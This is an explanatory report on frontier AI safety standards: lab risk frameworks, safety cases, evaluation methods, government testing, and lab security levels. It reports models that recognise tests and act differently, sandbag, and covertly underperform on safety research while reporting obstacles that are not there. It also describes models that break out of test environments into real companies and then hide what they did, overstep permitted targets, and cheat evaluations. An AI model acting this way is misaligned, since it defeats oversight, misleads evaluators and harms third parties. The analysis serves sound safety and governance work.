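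Anthropic's policy differs most in how much the company commits to doing. Until February 2026, Anthropic committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. It now lists its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry, and states that it can't commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. At the second biological threshold, for example, it recommends that labs protect their weights to roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. At that threshold, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to more uses.

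Anthropic reasons that if a careful lab pauses while others go ahead, the labs with the weakest protections set the pace. That could well be true, but this approach makes "safe enough" depend partly on what competitors do, which a lab under commercial pressure is poorly placed to judge. The policy's one check on this is that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve any decision to go ahead that relies heavily on comparisons with other labs. OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

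Critics say the other two frameworks are vague about what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary on the 2025 text, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI doesn't state how sure it must be that its safeguards work. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the tighter security in the latest version, but calls the new governance section thin and finds that Google DeepMind still relies on internal judgement. The section on self-governance covers the frameworks' overall quality.

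### One test result under all three

Suppose a lab recruits 40 people with biology degrees and no laboratory experience, and asks them to plan the production and release of a known pathogen. Half use the internet and today's free AI models. The other half also use the lab's new model, with its refusals switched off. Specialists mark the plans out of 100. The first group averages 35 and the second 55, but nobody produces a complete plan, and almost everyone in both groups does badly on the release part of the plan.

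This could easily count as High at OpenAI. The threshold concerns the creation of a known threat, so poor plans for releasing that threat matter less. People limited to the tools of 2021 would probably also have scored below 35, which would put the model's contribution above 20 points. If the model did count as High, OpenAI would need sufficient safeguards in place before releasing it.

Anthropic could reasonably conclude that the model does not meet its first threshold, which requires significant help with using the weapon as well as making it. That conclusion might change little, because the company has promised to keep its existing protections anyway. It would mainly affect Anthropic's next Risk Report, a public assessment the company publishes every three to six months.

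Google DeepMind would have to turn the score into expected harm. If its analysts assumed 100 would-be attackers a year, an increase of 2 in 100,000 in each one's chance of success, and 10,000 deaths from a successful attack, the model would add 20 expected deaths a year (100 × 0.00002 × 10,000). With 10 would-be attackers, it would add two. The test doesn't measure the number of attackers, so two competent teams could draw estimates from the same scores that differ tenfold.

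So the same model might need new safeguards at one lab and fall below the threshold at another, while the decision at a third might depend on a guess about criminals. Each lab could defend its decision under its own framework.

Real results are also often ambiguous, and then the burden of proof matters. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It paused work on the model. By 1 September, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports, further tests had convinced it that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI was cautious in pausing before it was sure. A lab that waited for proof would have kept working on the model for those three and a half weeks, and no outside standard requires either approach.

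### Safety cases

Some industries ask companies for a safety case instead of setting a fixed score to reach. In a safety case, a company argues step by step that its system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting, and backs each step with evidence. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper published in March by University of York researchers. Carmakers, hospitals and builders of tall buildings have since adopted safety cases.

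For the biological hazard, the top claim might be that offering a certain model through the lab's own app won't significantly raise the chance of an attack. Smaller claims would support it, for example that filters stop nearly all dangerous requests, that the lab would quickly notice someone getting around them, and that thieves can't take the weights. Each claim needs evidence and an argument for why that evidence is enough. If testers failed to get past the filters in 1,000 hours, the lab still has to explain why a determined group with a year to try would fail too. The case also depends on the stated use, so it would no longer hold if the lab published the weights.

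The labs have moved towards safety cases. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both include them in their frameworks, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists them among its new processes. Anthropic now asks for "a strong argument" at each threshold because it can't yet specify which tests would be sufficient. It concedes that one developer's idea of a good argument may be very different from another's, and suggests that third parties should eventually judge which arguments are adequate.

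Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In established industries, engineers start the safety case at the beginning of design and keep it up to date until the system is retired. They identify the hazards, set an acceptable level of risk, and record how each design decision reduces it. Frontier AI researchers have concentrated on the moment of release, and mostly argue that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. The paper compares this with aircraft, where makers test engines against bird strikes but the case for flying also depends on engineering choices made years earlier. For AI, the equivalent would include choices about training data and methods that limit what a model learns about weapons.

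The paper also finds weak reasoning in published examples. One puts test evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. Badly done safety cases become what engineers call "paper safety", documents that approve a decision someone has already made. The AI researcher Greenblatt objects to safety cases for a similar reason, arguing that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development.

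OpenAI's November account partly addresses this criticism. The company now evaluates models and safeguards during research, internal use and public release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. But its own advisory group and board committee oversee those decisions. Frontier labs have no equivalent of Britain's nuclear regulator, which has legal powers and decides whether to accept the safety case an operator writes.

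Safety cases also fit awkwardly with technical standards. Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal to turn them into fixed rules, because the method belongs to regulation that sets goals and lets companies show how they meet them. Two competent reviewers could disagree about the same case. A standard could still settle some things in advance, such as which hazards every case must cover, how much risk is tolerable and who reviews the argument.

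### Gaps in risk management

Older industries also have standards for the whole process of managing risk, and much of the trouble with frontier AI comes from fitting it into that process. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) examines each stage, from planning to reducing the risk. It sorts the problems according to whether scientists disagree, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or companies are not doing what everyone agrees they should.

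The difficulty starts at the planning stage, when an organisation is supposed to state what its product is for. This is manageable for an insulin pump, but a general-purpose model has no comparable list of uses, and its abilities change with the instructions and tools people give it. The organisation therefore also has to consider foreseeable misuse. Ziosi and colleagues find that the methods for doing this are immature and that most organisations don't list possible misuses systematically. Existing AI standards are of limited help because ISO/IEC 42001 and its companion on risk management, ISO/IEC 23894, mainly address systems built for particular tasks.

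An organisation should also set its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before it analyses the system and has a commercial reason to favour a particular result. Frontier labs do this only in part, publishing thresholds in advance without specifying which test results would cross them or how much risk may remain once safeguards are in place.

*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published by Britain's AISI on 12 October, sets out the technical practices and controls that AISI considers most urgently needed. AISI's main concern is that AI progress has outpaced several of the methods used to manage risk, especially because dangers now appear earlier, while a lab is still developing a model. Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, likewise says the guidance addresses gaps that appear during training and evaluation.

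That summer, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during testing. Constantin reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. A requirement that applied only at release would have come too late, so a standard for "safe enough" needs separate requirements for training, testing and use inside the lab.

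AISI does not want to impose requirements, so labs can ignore its statement. AISI hopes to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, which makes the statement an early step towards a standard.

### Is it too early for fixed thresholds?

There is a serious argument for waiting to set a numerical threshold, because researchers understand some of the main risks poorly and a number chosen now could be badly wrong. It could block useful models for no benefit if it were too strict, or let labs cite it as proof of safety while the real danger lay elsewhere if it were too lax. A threshold is also hard to change once companies have built their procedures around it.

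Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, accepts that premature rules, and even premature pressure to follow voluntary standards, could be ill-conceived, but says that mature research could take decades. Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, suggests that companies should treat safety commitments like early products, by publishing a rough version, seeing what goes wrong and improving it. On this view, critics should worry more about whether companies keep revising their frameworks and resolve open questions than about a lack of rigour.

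Aviation offers some support for the reply, since its one-in-a-billion target includes a number that regulators more or less made up. Anthropic has published nine versions of its framework since September 2023, and Google DeepMind has published four of its own since May 2024. In May 2026 Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons so that it more closely matched the danger the company had in mind, which is the kind of improvement Karnofsky hoped for.

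However, a company can also raise a threshold as its models approach it. According to its policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic judged on 10 February 2026 that its newest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, defined as the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher, but found this increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy. The current threshold is much higher. Models must be able to replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or AI progress must double in speed, probably because of automation. A separate entry on misaligned AI covers part of what the old threshold was for, and Anthropic published its reasons for the rewrite. But an outsider can't easily tell whether the company had learned that the old threshold was in the wrong place or had found it inconvenient.

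The reply to the sceptics is therefore right about provisional thresholds, as long as a company can't loosen its own thresholds alone. Anthropic's board approves changes to its policy in consultation with the trust. This gives some protection, but both bodies are part of the company's own governance. A shared standard could let a lab tighten a threshold at once but require outside agreement before the lab relaxed one.

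OpenAI now wants shared thresholds too. In *People must remain in control of the future*, it complains that it makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, and mentions a costly pause in training in September. It proposes a series of capability thresholds based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Labs would show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Perplexity is much easier to compare across labs than a phrase like "meaningful help". But it measures general ability, so a lab could use it to decide when to stop and check a model, but would still need other tests to find out whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

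## Is there an agreed way to test a frontier model?

As of early December 2026, there is no agreed way to test a frontier model. Evaluators share many practices and have several guides, most of them drafts, but no standard sets the testing choices that determine the score. Two competent teams can follow the same guidance to test the same model for the same danger and report very different scores.

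*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is one of the most detailed guides. The Network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. The guide covers tests marked by software. At most steps, the Network asks evaluators to record and justify their choice but doesn't tell them what to choose.

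### From a danger to a score

A lab that wants to know whether its new model could break into a company's network without human help chooses its own way to test it. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry group, describes three approaches among its members in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. The lab can compare the new model with an older one that it already considers safe, test for one skill that experts think is a bottleneck for attackers, or simulate most of an attack from start to finish. The simulation costs the most and gives the most direct evidence. The Forum adds that any method that rigorously links evidence to conclusions "may be equally valid".

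There is also no standard list of situations to test. After its models broke into real systems during tests in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted area. It has since added such an exercise.

Next, the lab builds or borrows tasks. To test whether a model can break into computers, evaluators often use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must retrieve hidden information from another machine. Tasks quickly become less useful. Once every leading model scores near the top, a test no longer separates them, and if the questions have leaked into a model's training data, a high score may reflect memory. The Network also warns that automatic marking encourages evaluators to choose tasks that software can mark. Software can easily confirm that a model found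 the flag, but not that it could have stayed unnoticed in a real company for a month. No standard sets how many tasks a test needs, how hard they should be or how many to keep secret.

The lab then tries to draw out the model's best performance, which evaluators call capability elicitation. This step involves the most choices:

| Choice | How it can change the result |
|---|---|
| **Version** | A checkpoint from partway through training may do worse than the finished model. The same model can also perform differently depending on which company runs it. |
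| **Safeguards** | With filters and monitoring on, the test measures the product. With them off, it comes closer to what someone who stole the weights would have. |
| **Tools** | A model that can run programs can attempt tasks that are out of reach for one that only writes text. |
| **Number of attempts** | More attempts mean more chances to succeed. |
| **Computing budget** | More reasoning usually raises the score, and always raises the cost. |

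The Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommends testing both the model alone and the complete system with its safeguards. A lab that runs both tests still has to decide which result should determine whether it releases the model.

Evaluators can also overdo elicitation. If they adjust their instructions until the model does well on a set of questions and then report its score on those questions, the score will be too high. As a rule of thumb, the Network suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and keeping the rest for the final test. This is one of the few numbers in its guide.

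Evaluators also have to choose how to score the results. If a model captures the flag in one attempt out of ten, they can record a 10% success rate or a solved task. When answers need judgement, another AI model often marks them, and someone has to check its marks against human ones. Models also sometimes cheat by looking up the answers online or finding a solution file left in the test environment, so evaluators need to read the logs before they treat a high score as evidence of skill.

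Finally, the lab has to work out how much real danger the score indicates. A model that solves 60% of the exercises doesn't necessarily have a 60% chance of breaking into a bank, where staff defend the network and there may be no way in. A release decision depends most on this step, but it has the least guidance. The Network's guide excludes interpreting results from its scope, and the Forum leaves it largely to expert judgement.

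### Why the number of attempts matters

Suppose the model gets into the test network in 2% of attempts. If an attacker can try 100 times, and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, or about 87%

One evaluator could report that a model succeeds in 2% of attempts, and another could report, just as correctly, that the same model has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The second figure is more relevant to an attacker who can easily try again and tell when an attempt has worked. The first may be closer to the danger for a weapon that takes months and rare materials to build.

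The calculation also holds only if the attempts are independent. If a model always gets into one of 50 test networks and never into the other 49, its average is still 2%, but extra attempts won't get it into any more of them. Readers can't tell these two cases apart when an evaluator publishes only the average.

A result of zero is easy to misread too. Suppose the model fails in all 50 trials. The highest true success rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is the rate p at which 50 failures in a row would happen 5% of the time:

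(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

At a true rate of 5.8%, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. To bring the upper limit down to 2%, the lab would need 149 trials without a success, and for 0.1% it would need about 3,000. Testing takes much longer when the tasks are long. The test runs in which Anthropic's models broke into outside systems took roughly 10 to 34 hours each, and 3,000 runs of even 10 hours would take 30,000 hours of model time.

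The Network tells evaluators to report their uncertainty and calculate how many test items they need, but it does not set a confidence level or a minimum number of trials. In February 2026, NIST published a statistical method for measuring uncertainty more precisely and demonstrated it on 22 frontier models and three common benchmarks. There is still no standard for how small a success rate a lab must rule out for a given danger.

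### Two tests that disagree about the same models

Two tests of OpenAI models show how much results can depend on the choice of test. After several of its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built an evaluation to see whether a model given a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its permitted target. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did.

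The UK's AISI also tested whether the models would stay within their limits, and the models' ranking reversed. In simulated exercises, Astra completed an attack on third parties, through software they relied on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Astra often recognised the limits of its task in its written reasoning and went past them anyway. When AISI instructed it that anything not listed was off limits, Astra overstepped much less often.

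Both results can be correct, because the exercises differed in their targets, wording and probably in how artificial they looked to the model. But they give a customer or regulator opposite answers about which model is more likely to stay within its limits. An agreed test would at least have let the two teams find out whether they disagreed about the models or had measured different things.

### Models that recognise a test

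All of these methods rely on a model behaving in a test roughly as it does in use. That is less likely when the model can tell a test from real use. It might avoid forbidden actions because it expects someone to be checking, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks of a certain kind, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, evaluators will see it misbehave in only 0.5% of them (10% × 5%), a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests would make the 0.5% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 5%.

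Models' recognition of tests became a bigger problem during 2026. In September, Transformer, an AI news publication, reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator that tested Astra before its release, concluded that this limited what its own results could show. Two months later, OpenAI reported still more signs of recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on the model's safety report. These reports understate the problem if a model recognises tests without mentioning it. The Network notes that this is possible and that researchers are still looking for ways to measure it. In its guide, the Network asks evaluators to report any recognition they see and discuss how it affects the result, but the guide doesn't specify how much recognition makes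 a test invalid.

If a model can tell that it is being tested, this weakens reassuring results much more than alarming ones. A model that completes a difficult cyberattack in a test has the skill, whether or not it believed the attack was real. But if it fails or declines, the evaluator can't be sure why.

Even an alarming result from a behavioural test can be ambiguous, because a model might do something in an obvious simulation that it wouldn't do in reality. Anthropic ran into this problem when it recreated one of its 2026 incidents as a simulation. In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5, the model from the original incident, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models did this only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to real situations.

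In the original incident, however, Mythos 5 had also repeatedly written that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems. Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it generally carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A lab therefore can't dismiss bad behaviour in a test just because the model wrote that it was in a simulation.

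### When a model does less than it can

On 4 November 2026, OpenAI published a study reporting that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling the researchers. Staff had noticed it abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist, according to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, which quotes the study. One researcher was using Astra to help evaluate whether models commit sabotage. The project made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

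To measure the effect, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. It changed only the names in the code, the comments and the documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol performed essentially the same on both versions.

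Open refusals explain little of the gap. It was still 5 percentage points when OpenAI left out the runs in which Astra plainly refused, and it fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI also left out every run in which the model's reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. Instructing Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. OpenAI thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation. It found no evidence that Astra was hiding its abilities or strategically obstructing safety research, though it couldn't rule out motives that the model never wrote down. The gap grew from almost nothing during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

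The study matters for testing because labs increasingly use AI models to write and run their evaluations, and a model that quietly does less could weaken those tests without the labs noticing. OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. The study also shows that changing only a task's description can cut a model's measured performance by more than a third. An evaluation that looks like safety research might therefore understate what a model can do elsewhere. Evaluators could check for this by running the same tasks under a neutral description, but existing guidance doesn't specifically require it.

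### The official guidance is mostly in draft

The main American document is NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests. CAISI released a first draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains. CAISI does not appear to have published a final version by early December. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". One response, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), pointed NIST to research on the reliability of agents. An agent that behaves well in one run and badly in the next can still have a respectable average score.

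A newer draft concerns uplift, which is how much more a model helps a person do something than the tools they already have. CAISI asked for comments on the draft on 24 November, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). All three lab frameworks compared earlier rely on some version of uplift for biological weapons, so agreement on how to measure it would be especially useful.

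NIST is also working on evaluation methods for AI in general. In July it launched a voluntary programme that tests models on data they can't have seen before, starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. In August it released the first draft of NIST AI 200-2 and took comments until 6 October (NIST, 2026). The draft helps organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests", according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). Tailored tests make sense for a hospital choosing software for its own patients, but they are less useful for comparing frontier labs, because the public needs to know whether two companies mean the same thing when they report that a model is below a danger threshold.

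The Frontier Model Forum's reports benefit from the contributions of people who test frontier models every day, but the reports describe member companies' practices and don't set requirements. The Forum calls its account of capability assessments a "snapshot" of current practice, and it said in an earlier brief that there was little scientific consensus to draw on.

This restraint is reasonable because fixed tests go out of date quickly, and labs might train their models to do well on them. A reporting standard would last longer and could let evaluators choose their methods while requiring them to state the model version, safeguards, tools, attempts, computing budget and uncertainty in the same form every time. The Network's guide already recommends reporting most of these items. If reporting them were compulsory, outsiders could at least see why two results differ.

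### What CAISI tests and what the public sees

The US government tests models through CAISI, which on 5 May 2026 announced voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to renegotiated ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release, in classified settings if necessary. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards so that evaluators can see what the underlying model can do. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

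Earlier testing with Anthropic uncovered ways around the company's safeguards, which Anthropic then fixed, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). But the public can't learn much from the total of 40, because the announcement didn't list the models, methods or results. CAISI has published some assessments, including one of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, which NIST says it evaluated in April.

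Even that ended in June, when administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the executive order on access to new models (Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). They also had it take down the May announcement. In November CAISI was still not publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), although the uplift draft later that month shows it can again publish guidance.

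Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of how a model assists a cyberattack could help attackers, and published test questions can end up in training data. The Frontier Model Forum suggests releasing some of the test material and keeping the rest hidden. CAISI could publish which model version it tested, under what conditions, and whether the result raised concerns, without revealing dangerous details.

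CAISI has few resources for its task, and its annual budget has stayed at $10 million for three fiscal years. A bill to give it a permanent legal basis would provide $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that it needs more resources, partly because companies pay the same experts far better. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, but noted that neither the labs nor the rest of the government has to act on its findings. The safety reports for three leading models listed several weaknesses found by the UK's AISI, which has more than three times as many staff as CAISI,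 and none found by CAISI.

CAISI's leadership has been unstable too. In April the White House removed one director four days into the job, and the next left after a few months. In October the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, according to a report in The Information that Reuters summarised. Supporters of closer ties to the White House told the Associated Press that such ties could bring CAISI more prominence and money, while critics feared that officials might change or mute its findings to suit the industry. Without a published method or results, an outsider would find it hard to tell whether that had happened.

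### Test environments that weren't sealed

Testing for dangerous abilities can itself cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that they also tried to hide what they had done.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 of its own test runs. It found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August it found a fourth, from January. An outside company had built all the exercises. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The instructions did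 not define which systems the models could attack.

One model took credentials from a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful package to a public software library. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Another model identified its target as real and stopped. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

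AISI's testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where the model took a series of unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

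A test environment can fail because the model breaks out, because nobody checked that the environment was closed, or because the testers opened it and trusted the model to behave. A standard would need rules for each case. It could require that someone other than the builder confirm the environment is isolated before a test starts, and that the instructions list the permitted targets. It could also set rules for live monitoring, how quickly testers must stop a run, and telling the owners of any system the model enters.

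The time limit matters even when monitoring works. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline got round a network restriction during training and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI didn't stop the run until about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. No outside standard sets how quickly OpenAI should have stopped it.

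The quality of the monitor matters as well. Anthropic later tested several monitors on records of its own incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but one that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

Existing guidance hardly covers any of this. The Network recommends turning off internet access where it isn't essential and isolating test environments carefully, but mainly to stop models cheating. It leaves tests of agents, which pose most of the danger here, to other documents. Anthropic has argued that test environments should meet the same security standard as any other system its models run in. It now sets requirements for the outside companies that test its unreleased models without cyber safeguards, but other labs can hire the same companies on different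 terms.

A sealed exercise is less realistic, and a model may more easily recognise it as a test. That is a reason to give a model wider access in stages. As with the biosafety rule for relatives of level 4 organisms, testers would start from a cautious assumption, in this case that an untested model can break out. They would connect it to real systems only after tests in a sealed environment suggest that it won't.

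## What security standard must a frontier lab meet?

As of early December 2026, no law or agreed standard specifies which attackers a frontier lab must be able to keep out. The laws in California and the EU require labs to address security but don't define how much is enough, so each lab sets its own target.

A lab has to protect more than its servers. Researchers need to work with the models, often from laptops, and contractors and suppliers have some access too. An attacker could get in through any of them, or persuade an employee to help. The weights are usually the most valuable thing to steal, because a thief avoids almost all the cost of making the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model of that kind would have cost less than half a cent per roughly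 750 words.

### What SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 establish

Business customers often ask software suppliers for one of two general security credentials. SOC 2 is an accounting firm's report on how a company protects its systems and its customers' data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria, and the company chooses its own controls to meet them. For a Type 1 report, the auditor assesses whether the controls are well designed. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

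ISO/IEC 27001 is a management-system standard, the information-security counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001. A company decides which parts of its business the certificate will cover, assesses its risks, and chooses controls. It must justify leaving out any of the 93 controls on the standard's reference list. An outside certifier then checks the system and returns every year.

Both credentials are useful evidence that a company does basic things consistently, such as closing the accounts of people who leave, and that someone independent has looked. But neither specifies which attackers the company must be able to stop. If a lab's rule is that managers review access to the weights every three months, the lab passes that check when they do so, even if 500 people have access. A dishonest researcher among them could open the file without breaking any access control. An intelligence service might use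 a software flaw that nobody else knows about, and an auditor who samples records wouldn't find it. The certificate might also cover only the lab's commercial product, not the research systems that hold its unreleased models.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND instead worked out roughly what a lab would need to stop each of five groups of attackers, sorted by their people, time and money. To do this, its researchers interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights. The table uses RAND's attacker definitions, which Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reprint in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*.

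| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| **SL1** | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, software updates, limits on who can open sensitive files |
| **SL2** | One capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, logs of all sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| **SL3** | Ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Approval by more than one person, software that makes the weights hard to copy, an insider-threat programme |
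| **SL4** | 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's resources | Isolated storage, tests of employees' integrity, vetting of investors |
| **SL5** | 1,000 specialists with years, up to $1 billion and a state's long-established access | Storage with no outside network connection, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers |

Each level includes the protections of the levels below it. Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another, because a thief who can bribe an engineer doesn't need to break the encryption. RAND therefore calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

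The change from SL2 to SL3 matters most for a lab's own staff, because SL2 doesn't address insiders at all. Suppose each person with access to the weights has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of stealing them, whether for money or under threat. With 500 such people acting independently, the chance of at least one theft a year is:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39, or about 39%

With 20 people it is about 2%, and it falls much further if nobody can copy the weights without a second person's approval. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could be secure only if the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impractical. Better software could reduce the need for it by letting researchers use a model without being able to copy it.

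The experts largely agreed on the first two levels but disagreed more about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND defines even SL5, the highest level, only as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most operations by those states, and in 2024 it considered that level unachievable.

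RAND's levels provide a measure and a provisional list of controls, but they don't assign anyone to check compliance or set consequences for failing. RAND says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. They still fill a gap in general security frameworks, which let each organisation define its own needs. RAND considers that reasonable when a company mainly risks its own money, but not when the public would bear much of the harm.

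Research secrets need separate treatment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is about a 2.8-fold gain each year. An employee can give away such a method in a short conversation, so locking up one file doesn't protect it. The main protection is to split up knowledge so that few people know a whole method. A lab might reasonably aim for SL4 for its weights and SL2 for its secrets, so a claim to have "reached SL3" means little unless the lab also names what it is protecting.

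### What labs promise, and who has confirmed it

Anthropic has published more than most labs. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced stronger protections against theft of its model weights (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Under its policy at the time, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists protection at RAND's levels among the measures changed in the February 2026 rewrite of the policy. The new version extended Anthropic's protections to cover threats from insiders. In it, Anthropic also recommended that the industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

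OpenAI and Google DeepMind also promise tighter security for more dangerous models, but *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on lab security, finds that companies rarely specify which measures they would add. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) reports that the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft cite different sources, including SOC 2, RAND's security levels and US government security controls. Outsiders therefore can't easily compare the companies' promises.

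No outside assessor appears to have published a finding that any frontier lab meets a particular RAND level, and the available figures are estimates. In *Security*, a talk given in May 2025, Lisa Thiergart guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and that some were much further behind. Thiergart co-leads a group that works with the labs on security, so this is an informed guess, but the group also exists to promote stronger protection. About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the labs at roughly SL3. If that is right, they could probably stop a criminal gang but not a standard operation by a leading intelligence agency.

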